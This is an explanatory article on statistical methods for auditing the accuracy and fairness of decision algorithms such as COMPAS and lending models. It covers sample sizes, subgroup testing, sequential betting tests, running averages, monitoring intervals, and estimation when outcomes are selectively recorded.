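| True gap around a rate of 30% | Actual positives per group | People per group if 10% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 800 |
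| 10 points | 330 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 82,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires roughly four times as many recorded predictions and outcomes. The smallest gap worth detecting depends on decision margins, which a later section discusses.

An audit with 50 actual positives per group would detect a true 5-point gap less than 10 percent of the time. With so few people, an estimated gap has to be at least 18 points to be statistically significant, so any gap the audit did detect would appear more than three times its true size or, occasionally, in the wrong direction.

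### Intersectional groups

These requirements are hard to meet for *intersectional groups*, which combine several characteristics, such as Black women under 25. An algorithm can perform well for women and for Black people overall but poorly for Black women, so checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Auditing all of them with 13,000 people each would require about 34 million people.

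Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, adapt the test to the size of the group. They mostly study selection rates, meaning the share of a group that gets a favourable prediction, compared with the share among everyone else. The auditor starts with four counts: favourable and unfavourable predictions, inside and outside the group. If all four are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald interval. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation, which has three parts:

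1. Add one imaginary person to each of the four counts. This represents a starting assumption that every combination of rates is equally plausible.
2. Draw many sets of four probabilities from the distribution that these counts imply (a Dirichlet distribution), and calculate the difference in selection rates for each.
3. Take the middle 95 percent of the differences as the interval, and flag the group if it excludes zero.

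Ferrara and colleagues trained their own models on the Adult and COMPAS data, so the results don't describe COMPAS's own scores. Three groups from the Adult data show what the Bayesian step changes.

| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 points | −19.0 to 48.8 points |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 points | −17.6 to 17.6 points |
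| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 points | −12.7 to −9.7 points |

For the group of two, the Wald interval is about one point wide. The bootstrap gave the same interval, so resampling did not help.

They also compared their test with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using 20 random training-test splits of each dataset. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the 10-point rule's result changed in roughly half the splits, while the new test's result was the same every time. In the Adult data, the new test flagged a gap of under 10 points in a large group, which the 10-point rule did not. That is an improvement only if a gap that small matters, since a test for a nonzero gap will flag a gap of any size if the group is large enough.

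The method also shows when an audit cannot find anything. If 30 percent of all predictions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable predictions before the test flags it. If 90 percent are unfavourable, the smallest group the test can flag is 35 people who all get unfavourable predictions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range below such limits the "no-power zone".

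For very small groups, the starting assumption strongly affects the result. When Ferrara and colleagues based it on the training data instead, the upper limit for the group of two fell from 49 points to between 0 and 4, depending on how much weight they gave those data. With only two people, the limit mostly reflects the assumption, so the auditor should state it and show the result under another one.

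### Checking many subgroups at once

The size-adaptive procedure tests each group separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. An auditor who tests 58 independent groups this way has a 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the algorithm treats them all equally. (Repeating one test every month causes a similar problem, which the next section takes up.)

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) offers two solutions, depending on what the auditor wants to report. *Certifying* sets limits on the gap for every subgroup that all hold at once with, say, 90 percent confidence. *Flagging* lists subgroups with a harmful gap, and no more than a chosen share of those listed should be there by mistake.

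Certification uses the bootstrap to estimate how far each signed gap might be wrong, rather than to recalculate a biased summary. The auditor resamples the whole log and records how far each subgroup's gap moves from its original value. Gaps move much more in small subgroups than in large ones, so the auditor scales each movement by the subgroup's size, then keeps only the largest from each resample. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor finds the value t that 90 percent of these largest movements fall below. Each subgroup's limit is its estimated gap minus t, with t scaled back to the subgroup's size. Whenever the largest scaled error is within t, the limits hold for all subgroups.

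In tests with artificial data, limits that were supposed to hold simultaneously 90 percent of the time did so in 84 percent of trials with 100 cases and 88 percent of trials with 1,600, so the stated confidence is slightly too high for small logs. Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS and certified that, among people rated higher risk, the rate of new arrests was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. When they extended the comparison to 58 combinations of race, sex and age, they could support Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value for several groups of Black defendants but not all.

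To decide which subgroups to flag, the auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points, and calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the chance of an estimated gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap were exactly 5 points. The auditor then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. If there are 50 subgroups and 10 percent of flags are allowed to be false, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that subgroup and every one ranked before it.

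Cherian and Candès accept some false flags because wrongly raising an alarm does less damage than wrongly certifying an algorithm as fair. Their procedure was cautious in 1,000 trials on income data, where the average share of false flags never exceeded 4.5 percent, against a permitted 10 percent.

In the COMPAS data, Cherian and Candès looked for subgroups with a false positive rate at least 5 points above the average. Among Black defendants, their method flagged the younger ones. It also flagged nearly every other subgroup under 25, so COMPAS's false positives are a problem for young defendants generally, which ProPublica's comparison by race could not show. The method also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for a predictive value at least 5 points below average.

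Their file has 6,781 people, so it almost certainly includes many of the 998 whom ProPublica added by mistake. This doesn't affect the flags for false positives, but it makes the findings on predictive value less certain.

### Harm to groups too small to test

If an audit fails an algorithm only when the evidence is strong, the algorithm can harm a small group for years and still pass. Suppose a standard requires 75 percent accuracy for every group, and the algorithm is right for 12 of 20 people in one group and 1,200 of 2,000 in another. Both rates are 60 percent. Himmelreich and colleagues add and subtract 1.64 standard errors, which gives a range of 42 to 78 percent for the small group and 58 to 62 percent for the large one. The small group's range includes 75 percent, so only the large group's result is clearly below the standard.

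They argue that some proposed fixes make this worse. One, from Michael Kearns and colleagues, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the records, then compares the result with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the records can never fail, even if every prediction about it is wrong. The rule also favors companies that collect little data about a group. An algorithm with 15 percent accuracy for a group and 85 percent overall would pass if the group made up 1 percent of the records, since 0.7 × 0.01 is 0.007. It would fail if the company collected more data about the group and its share rose to 20 percent.

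Himmelreich and colleagues propose making the burden of proof explicit. An "optimist" presumes that the algorithm is fair and fails it only if some group's upper limit is below the standard. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and passes it only if every group's lower limit is above the standard. In the example, the small group passes the optimist's test because its upper limit is 78 percent, but fails the pessimist's because its lower limit is 42 percent. The pessimist's rule gives a company a reason to collect more data about small groups, whereas the optimist's may give it a reason not to.

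Himmelreich and colleagues tested that concern by training models on growing portions of standard fairness datasets. The optimistic estimate generally rose with more data, but the extra data also improved the models. When a company gathers more records only for the audit, its model doesn't improve, so the experiment doesn't remove the concern.

The pessimist's rule can fail a good algorithm simply because a group is small. Because it uses the Wald formula, it can also pass an algorithm on too little evidence. If the algorithm is right for all five members of a group, the standard error is zero and the lower limit is 100 percent. The Wilson formula with the same 1.64 gives a lower limit of 65 percent, which correctly fails the 75 percent standard. Both rules also compare each group with a fixed minimum rather than with other groups, so an algorithm known to be 76 percent accurate for one group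 and 95 percent accurate for another would pass despite the 19-point gap.

The pessimist's rule (with Wilson limits) seems the better default of the two when a mistake can deny someone a loan or their freedom, because the company can usually get more evidence and the people affected can't. If the company can't get more either, the auditor should report the small group as undetermined, with its interval, instead of as passing. Sometimes a little more evidence would be enough to decide. In the example, ten more people, predicted with the same 60 percent accuracy, would bring the small group's upper limit just below 75 percent, and the algorithm would fail under either rule.

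## Following accuracy and fairness over time

The previous section covered how to measure accuracy and gaps on one fixed batch of cases. But lenders and courts use algorithms for years, and in that time the model or the people it assesses may change. To notice such changes, an auditor needs a running estimate and a way to check it repeatedly without raising too many false alarms. Even then, a lender that waits a year for outcomes will see any change at least a year late.

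### Three running averages

*Prequential* evaluation, also known as test-then-train, tests the model on each new case before updating it on that case. The model is therefore never scored on a case it has already learned from. If the algorithm under audit doesn't learn from new cases, the auditor only has to score the log in order.

Let e_k be the error on case k: 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. (A Brier penalty works too.) After i cases, the auditor can average the errors in three ways:

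whole history = (e_1 + … + e_i) / i

sliding window = (e_(i−w+1) + … + e_i) / w

fading average = Σ f^(i−k) · e_k / Σ f^(i−k)

The window covers only the latest w cases. The fading average includes every case, but multiplies each case's weight by the *fading factor* f, slightly below 1, whenever a new one arrives. With f = 0.99, the newest case has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, and the one a hundred cases back 0.37. The fading average is easy to update because the auditor has to store only its numerator and denominator, rather than all w errors in a window. For each new case, the auditor multiplies both by f, then adds e_i to the numerator and 1 to the denominator.

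Giving older cases less weight makes the estimate less precise. With a factor of f = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, but the estimate is as precise as an ordinary average of (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 199 cases because many older cases still contribute a little. At 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 199), or 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose the algorithm's accuracy is 90 percent for 2,000 cases and then suddenly drops to 80 percent. The table shows the average value of each estimate after the drop.

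| Cases since the drop | Whole history | Window of 199 | Fading factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 89.5% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| 200 | 89.1% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| 400 | 88.3% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The whole-history average hardly changes. The fading average reacts faster than the window average at first, but the old cases take longer to lose all their influence on it.

The best factor depends on the size of the change the auditor wants to detect. A factor of 0.999 gives an estimate as precise as one from 1,999 cases, with a standard error of 0.7 points, but the estimate takes 693 cases to move halfway to a new level. A factor of 0.99 takes only 69 cases, but it is nearly useless for detecting a 2-point drop, which is smaller than its standard error.

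Fading averages can also show a false gap between groups when one group has more cases than the other. For example, suppose an algorithm's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent for everyone on the same day, and the log gains ten cases a day from group A and one a day from group B. If the auditor keeps a separate fading average for each group, with a factor of 0.99 per case, then after ten days group A's estimate will have fallen to about 84 percent while group B's is still at 89, a gap of 5 points. Reducing the weights once a day, rather than once per case, avoids this because both averages then cover the same period. Group B's estimate will be noisier, which reflects how few recent cases the log has for that group.

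### What forgetting costs in stable conditions

Forgetting old cases is worthwhile only if it does little harm when nothing has changed. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, proved that all three averages approach the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve on the data. The proof assumes that the cases are independent, that the process producing them does not change, and that the model keeps learning until its own error rate approaches the Bayes error. The result also requires a large enough w for the window and is only approximate for the fading average, because an average over a fixed number of cases keeps fluctuating however long the log gets.

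These assumptions exclude the changes auditors look for, so the evidence on detecting change comes from experiments. Gama and colleagues simulated four data streams with an abrupt change and ran two learning algorithms on each. They applied the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far a series exceeds its own past average and raises an alarm when the total climbs too far above its lowest point. The test missed the change in seven of the eight combinations when applied to the whole-history average. With windows and fading factors, it raised no false alarms and found the change in every run except one or two of the ten in one combination.

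It is doubtful that fading factors detect changes faster than sliding windows, though Gama and colleagues recommend them partly because they seemed to. Their tests included a factor of 0.999 and a window of 2,000, which are about equally precise. The fading factor had a shorter average delay in four of the eight combinations and a longer one in the other four. Fading factors do save memory, but an auditor with a complete log hardly needs the saving.

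"Estimated and True Accuracy" also tests a more sensitive detector, which monitors the ratio of a short-term average to a long-term one. This detector cut the typical delay from thousands of cases to hundreds, but it missed some changes and, in the worst combination, gave false alarms in five of the ten runs.

### Estimating the accuracy of a model that keeps learning

If a model learns from every case, even a perfectly stable population leaves the auditor with a problem, because most of the recorded errors belong to earlier versions. Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh (2025), in *OEUVRE*, deal with this by scoring each new case twice, once with the current model and once with the previous one. Their estimate of the current model's average loss is

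L_t = new loss + (1 − γ_t) · (L_(t−1) − old loss)

where "new loss" and "old loss" are the two models' penalties on the same case. Suppose the previous estimate was 0.20, the old model's loss on the new case is 0.30, the new model's is 0.25, and γ is 0.1. The new estimate is 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.30) = 0.16. The case was harder than average for both models, but the new model did better on it, so the estimate falls. An ordinary average would have risen, because 0.25 is above 0.20.

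The weight γ_t controls how much of the old estimate to discard. Pardeshi and colleagues set it using *algorithmic stability*, a limit on how much one additional case can change a model's losses. Mathematicians have derived such limits for many learning methods. If the cases are drawn independently from an unchanging population and the changes to the model shrink towards zero, the estimate converges to the current model's true average loss.

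Experiments compared OEUVRE with sliding windows, fading factors and two other estimators. These competitors had an unrealistic advantage because each one's settings were chosen after the fact, using the true loss. OEUVRE still generally matched or beat them on linear regression, on combining expert predictions, and on neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. The results were more mixed when each update of the neural network estimate used only 8 test cases instead of 128. On real data whose patterns shifted, OEUVRE performed reasonably well under gradual and seasonal changes but worse under abrupt ones.

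The method is of little use to an outside auditor of a fixed algorithm. If the model never changes, the two losses are always equal, the best weight is 1/t, and the formula reduces to the whole-history average, which is the slowest of the three averages to reflect a change in the population. The method also requires running both versions of the model on each case, which an auditor can't do with only a log of predictions.

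### How false alarms accumulate

An auditor who keeps a running estimate may want to test it every time new outcomes arrive. A standard test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm only if the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm if two groups have identical true rates and the auditor repeats the test after each equal-sized batch.

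| Number of tests | Testing all records so far | Testing only the newest batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

The risk grows more slowly in the middle column because successive tests share most of their records. If the auditor never stops testing, the risk approaches 100 percent in both columns.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5 percent among the tests. An auditor who doesn't know how many there will be can allow 2.5 percent for the first, 1.25 percent for the second, and keep halving, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. But the tenth test gets only 0.005 percent, so it will miss all but the clearest gaps.

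### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets the auditor check the results after every case and stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the algorithm treats two groups differently. If the groups' true rates are equal, no betting strategy can make money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the rates differ.

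The test works as follows:

1. Set the wealth K_0 to 1, and choose the permitted chance of a false alarm, α.
2. Before seeing the next pair of predictions, one from each group, choose a bet λ between −1 and 1. A positive bet means that the auditor expects a higher rate in the first group.
3. Observe the two predictions, Y_A and Y_B. For yes-or-no predictions these are 1 or 0, but any probabilities from 0 to 1 will do.
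4. Multiply the wealth by the payoff: K_t = K_(t−1) · (1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)).
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, stop and reject the claim that the rates are equal. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The threshold is 20 for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. To compare false negative rates, the auditor would draw the pairs from the actual positives in each group and count negative predictions.

The threshold comes from *Ville's inequality*. If wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and never grows on average, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose that the rates are equal and the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which is 1/α for α = 0.05. The average wealth over many such audits can't exceed the initial 1 dollar. If more than 5 percent of the audits ended with 20 dollars or more, they alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

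Suppose an algorithm gives a positive prediction to 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and the auditor always bets 0.2. The pair favours A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2. It favours B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent, which multiplies the wealth by 0.8. In the other half of cases, the two predictions are the same and the wealth doesn't change. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

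0.3 · ln 1.2 + 0.2 · ln 0.8 = 0.010

or about 1 percent per pair. Since ln 20 is 3.0, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 pairs on average. Luck matters a great deal, however: about four in five audits would finish somewhere between 100 and 600 pairs.

The best fixed bet for these rates is 0.2. Betting 0.1 is safer but slower, at about 400 pairs. Betting 0.5 is too risky, because the losses outweigh the gains and about half of such audits would never reach 20. A fixed-size test would need about 380 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the same gap. This comparison makes betting look more efficient than it would be in practice, because only someone who already knew both rates could choose 0.2.

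In practice, the auditor has to learn the bet from the data. Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after every pair with a standard algorithm called Online Newton Step, which keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. They prove that the average number of pairs needed grows at most in proportion to

(1/Δ²) · log(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the true gap. As with a fixed-size test, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

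If the records run out before the wealth reaches 20, the auditor can still draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject equality if the wealth is at least U/α. With a final wealth of 8, the chance of rejection is 8/20, or 40 percent. The auditor may do this only once, and only if no more data will arrive. The step is mathematically valid, but a lender would have good reason to object to a verdict that depended on a random draw.

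### Ignoring gaps too small to matter

An auditor can test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance ε, since an audit rarely needs to show that the gap is exactly zero. The test uses two betting games, each starting with 1 unit of wealth. One has the payoff 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − ε), and the other swaps groups A and B. Each game bets only on a gap in its own direction and has a wealth threshold of 2/α, which is 40 for a 5 percent test.

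In the example with rates of 50 and 40 percent, a 5-point tolerance raises the average number of pairs needed from about 300 to about 1,450, even with the best possible bet. The number grows as the true gap gets closer to the tolerance.

### Experiments with the betting test

Chugg and colleagues tested their method on records of credit defaults, a US census and health insurance, using models that violated equal opportunity. The gap was about 3 points for the credit data and 6 points for the insurance data. They compared betting with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. They ran the permutation test on successive batches, first without correction and then with the halving allowances described above.

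The uncorrected test raised far too many false alarms. In a few cases it detected a real gap sooner than the betting test, but only with a false-alarm rate of about 50 percent. The corrected version was too conservative and generally slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method for a given rate. Chugg and colleagues deliberately left out other sequential tests, so these results show that betting outperforms repeated batch tests, but not whether it is the best sequential method.

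### When the algorithm or the sampling changes

The betting test also works when rates change over time. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the two groups' rates are equal at every moment, even if both vary. If a gap opens after n pairs and never closes, the average time to detect it is at most n plus a term of the same form as before. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for the first 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. The betting test detected the change and stayed within its false-alarm limit. Even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its limit, because shuffling the labels assumes that the order of the records doesn't matter.

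Adjusting the bet is important because an auditor who kept betting 0.2 during a long fair period would lose about 1 percent of the wealth per pair. After 300 fair pairs, the typical wealth would be 0.05. If the 10-point gap then appeared, reaching 20 would take another 600 pairs instead of 300. An adaptive bet loses less because it stays closer to zero while there is nothing to win.

The guarantee doesn't cover a gap that opens and closes again, which the test may miss. A wealth of 20 is evidence that the rates differed at some point, but not necessarily that they differ now. If the company fixed its algorithm last month, the test could still cross the threshold this month because of earlier winnings. The auditor should check a recent window or fading average before claiming that a gap still exists.

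The test can also handle a log that over-represents some people, provided that the auditor knows the chances of selection. As in the earlier example of a log with too few records from South, each prediction gets a weight ω, its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. The payoff becomes

1 + λ · L · (ω_A · Y_A − ω_B · Y_B)

where L is 1 divided by twice the largest possible weight, which stops the payoff from going below zero. The selection rule can differ between groups and change over time, as long as the auditor fixes it before drawing each case. If the population shares are themselves estimates, the auditor also needs limits on how wrong they could be.

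Uneven sampling makes the test slower. In the South example, the largest weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so L is 0.2 and the theoretical limit on the average number of pairs grows at least 25-fold. The actual delay can be much shorter than this worst case. On the insurance data, Chugg and colleagues over-sampled some regions in three different ways. The test was slower in all three cases than with uniform sampling, but still faster than the corrected permutation test on uniformly sampled data.

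### Intervals that hold at every moment

The wealth doesn't show how large the gap is. To estimate its size, the auditor needs an interval that stays reliable when checked repeatedly. Researchers in *runtime verification*, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run, call an interval *pointwise* sound if, at any one moment, it has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. They call it *uniformly* sound if there is at least a 95 percent chance that it contains the true value at every moment, from the first case onwards.

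Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula of each kind for a rate that doesn't change. After t independent cases, the interval extends this far either side of the observed rate:

pointwise: √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

uniform: √(1.1 · (2 ln(π ln(t)/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows, in percentage points. The second column shows the ordinary large-sample margin for comparison.

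| Cases | Ordinary, at 90% accuracy | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 28.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The pointwise margin is wider than the ordinary one because it holds for any sample size and any true rate. The uniform margin is a little more than twice as wide as the pointwise one, so a uniform interval needs four or five times as many cases to be equally precise. For a gap between two groups' rates, the auditor can compute an interval for each rate using δ/2, then subtract one interval from the other.

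A pointwise interval can't do the same job. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, prove that such an interval for a fair coin is certain to exclude the true value at some point if the tosses continue forever, because chance fluctuations in an average shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does. For δ = 0.05, the proof requires more than about 10^17 tosses, but the table of repeated tests shows that false alarms become a practical problem after a handful of checks.

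Henzinger and colleagues also drop the assumption that cases are independent. They model the system as a *Markov chain*, in which the next event depends only on the current state, and some of that state may be hidden from the auditor. Their estimates are much less precise as a result. For example, a bank might alternate between a lenient manager, who approves 90 percent of applications, and a strict one, who approves 10 percent, with each staying for years. An auditor who saw only the lenient manager's decisions would confidently overestimate the long-run approval rate.

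To guard against this, the auditor must supply an upper limit on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the system's starting point stops mattering. An auditor with only a log may have no good way to choose this limit. For a simple rate, a pointwise interval then needs more cases than it would if the cases were independent, by a factor of 9 times the mixing time. With a mixing time of 10 steps, that is 90 times as many. The calculation took less than a millisecond per new event in experiments on simulated lending and college admissions.

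The share of correct predictions so far can be calculated from the record, but any statement about the next applicants must assume that the algorithm and the population will change slowly or in a known way. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can give a sound interval for the long-run rate if the system may change in any way. An algorithm could be right every time until some unknown case and wrong every time after it, and no record that ends before that case could be used to predict the change.

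### Monitoring COMPAS

The replay of the COMPAS records by Baumeister and colleagues also shows how soon a monitor would have noticed the gaps in error rates. To prevent false alarms from the first few cases, they start each group with some imaginary ones. The estimated rate is

(observed errors + γκ) / (observed cases + κ)

where γ is a starting guess for the rate and κ is the number of imaginary cases behind it. For COMPAS they used γ = 0.5 and κ = 100, so each group began with 100 imaginary people, 50 of them rated high risk. The monitor raised an alarm whenever two groups' false positive or true positive rates differed by more than 10 points.

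The first complete outcomes arrived after two years, and within a month the monitor had flagged a gap between Black and white defendants. The gap then stayed well above the limit. The paper's program counts only scores above 6 as high risk, whereas ProPublica's cut-off was 5, so the rates aren't directly comparable with ProPublica's. Flagging a gap within a month is still plausible. With a true gap of 21 points, like the one ProPublica found, the imaginary cases would keep the estimated gap below 10 points until each group had about 88 people without a new arrest. ProPublica's counts work out at about 120 Black and 100 white defendants without a new arrest each month.

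The monitor has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. When both groups are the same size and have a true rate of 35 percent, the chance that the estimates differ by more than 10 points at a given moment is at most about 0.3 percent. The total risk is higher over a long run, and groups of different sizes can cause a false alarm even when the recorded rates match the true ones. Suppose the true false positive rate is 30 percent in both groups, and the log has 400 people without a new arrest in one and 20 in the other. The imaginary cases raise the first estimate to 34 percent and the second to 47 percent, so the monitor reports a gap of 13 points. Black and white defendants were similar enough in number that this can't explain the COMPAS result, but it could easily produce false alarms about smaller groups. A starting guess close to the overall rate would mostly solve the problem.

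Baumeister and colleagues chose such settings by simulation. In a simulated company that hired 50 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a monitor with 24 imaginary cases per group raised alarms steadily from about the 85th time step. It raised none when the company hired both at 50 percent. They also simulated 2,000 rounds of university seminar applications, with 100 applicants each. One algorithm was designed to equalise acceptance rates between men and women, but it still set off 1,031 alarms when the monitor used 54 imaginary cases and a limit of 8.5 points.

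With a limit of 10 points and 80 imaginary cases, an algorithm that chose applicants at random set off 187 times as many alarms as the equalising one. With 30 imaginary cases, it set off only about 6 times as many. These ratios mainly show how well the monitor separates rates that an algorithm has deliberately balanced from rates that differ by luck. They are little evidence of how well it detects unfair treatment, since random selection gives men and women the same chance. The counts also don't show how many of the 2,000 rounds had at least one alarm, because one unlucky round can produce many.

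The betting test would have provided the missing guarantee after a moderate delay. With ProPublica's false positive rates of 45 and 23 percent and the best fixed bet, the wealth would reach 20 after about 60 pairs of Black and white defendants without a new arrest, or less than three weeks of screenings. This would show only that the rates were not always equal. Showing a gap of more than 10 points, the limit that Baumeister and colleagues used, would take about 255 pairs, or two and a half months. An auditor who had to learn the bet from the data would need somewhat longer, but the delay would still be short compared with the two-year wait for outcomes.

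## When outcomes are recorded only for some cases

An auditor who waits long enough will see most late outcomes, but some outcomes are never recorded. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if a judge releases that person before trial. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because an earlier decision selects which cases get an outcome, or "label". The COMPAS records have a milder form of this problem, because some defendants spent part of the follow-up window in jail.

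The missing outcomes can distort estimates of accuracy because lenders refuse the applicants who look risky, and an algorithm may predict better or worse for those applicants than for the rest. The distortion would be small if lenders refused people at random.

Suppose a lender received 1,000 applications. An algorithm predicted "repay" or "default" for every applicant, but loan officers made the decisions and approved 600. The algorithm was right about 540 of those 600 borrowers, or 90 percent. Nobody can check its predictions for the 400 rejected applicants, so any estimate of its accuracy over all 1,000 depends on what the auditor assumes about those predictions.

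| Assumption about the 400 refused applicants | Accuracy over all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was as accurate on them as on the approved applicants | 90% |
| None | 54 to 94% |
| Within each risk band, it was as accurate on them as on the approved | 84% |
| Within each risk band, its accuracy on them was at most 10 points higher or lower | 80.0 to 87.7% |
| None, but chance decided which officer handled each application | 70.4 to 90.4% |
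| Chance decided the officer, and accuracy among approved applicants falls in a straight line as officers approve more | 85% |

### The range without assumptions

If the algorithm was wrong about all 400 refused applicants, its predictions were correct for 540 of the 1,000 applicants, or 54 percent. If it was right about all 400, its accuracy was 94 percent. This range is 40 percentage points wide because 40 percent of the applicants have no recorded outcome, so ten times as many records from the same lender would not narrow it. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from the late 1980s onwards.

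A range this wide is still enough to answer some questions. For example, a regulator that required 95 percent accuracy could fail the algorithm without knowing anything about the refused applicants.

Missing outcomes can make error rates even less certain than they look, because they affect both the number of errors and the number of people to divide by. Suppose 510 of the 600 borrowers repaid, and the algorithm had wrongly predicted default for 30 of them. With repayment as the positive outcome, the false negative rate among approved applicants is 30 out of 510, or 6 percent. The algorithm predicted default for 280 of the refused applicants and repayment for the other 120. If it was wrong about all 400, the false negative rate over all applicants is 310 out of 790, or 39 percent. If it was right about all 400, the rate is 30 out of 630, or 5 percent. The rate among approved applicants is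 therefore close to the lowest possible rate for all applicants.

### Reweighting and doubly robust estimates

The lender's files put half the applicants in a low-risk band and half in a high-risk band.

| | Low risk | High risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Correct predictions among the approved | 432 (96%) | 108 (72%) | 540 (90%) |
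| Weight of each approved applicant | 1.11 | 3.33 | |
| Correct predictions, weighted | 480 | 360 | 840 (84%) |

The arithmetic is the same as for a log with too few records from one region, but the justification is weaker. That log held a random sample from each region, whereas loan officers chose whom to approve, so the auditor must assume that within each band their choice had nothing to do with whether the algorithm would be right. Statisticians call this assumption *unconfoundedness* or, in this setting, *missing at random*. It fails if officers rejected applicants for something the files omit, such as an evasive answer in an interview, and those applicants are harder to predict. The 84 percent estimate would then be too high. Reweighting also raises the standard error from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points, because 150 people now represent 500.

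Narrower bands make the assumption more believable but can leave some bands with no approved applicants to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the files contain everything relevant. They propose using the experts' agreement instead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that if many officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, the method fills in the bad outcome for those applicants. This is reasonable if the officers agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the auditor will count predictions that reflect the same prejudice as correct.

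Instead of weighting, an auditor could build a model of how often the algorithm is right for each kind of applicant and average the model's figures over everyone. *Doubly robust* estimation combines both approaches. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, adapt it to the evaluation of risk scores. For accuracy, the estimate is the average over all applicants, approved or not, of

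m(x) + (a / e(x)) · (r − m(x))

Here m(x) is the modelled chance that the algorithm is right about an applicant with characteristics x, and e(x) is the modelled chance that the applicant is approved. For approved applicants, a is 1, and r is 1 if the algorithm was right and 0 if it was wrong. For refused applicants, a is 0, so only m(x) remains. The second term corrects for the error in m(x) among approved applicants, giving more weight to those with a low e(x).

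The table shows what happens in the lending example when the auditor gets one or both ingredients wrong. Each pair of figures gives the low-risk band first.

| Approval chances | Modelled accuracy | Reweighting | Model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 30% (correct) | 90%, 90% (wrong) | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| 60%, 60% (wrong) | 96%, 72% (correct) | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| 60%, 60% (wrong) | 90%, 90% (wrong) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

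The doubly robust estimate requires only one of its two models to be correct, but both models use recorded characteristics, so unrecorded information, such as an evasive answer, can still bias it.

The same formula gives error rates. Replacing r with the actual outcome y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and m(x) with a model of the outcome gives each applicant an estimated outcome φ. The true positive rate is then the sum of φ over applicants whom the algorithm predicted positive, divided by the sum of φ over all applicants. A single φ means little on its own and can exceed 1. For example, an applicant who repaid, with a modelled repayment chance of 70 percent and an approval chance of 30 percent, gets a φ of 1.7.

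### Allowing for unrecorded differences

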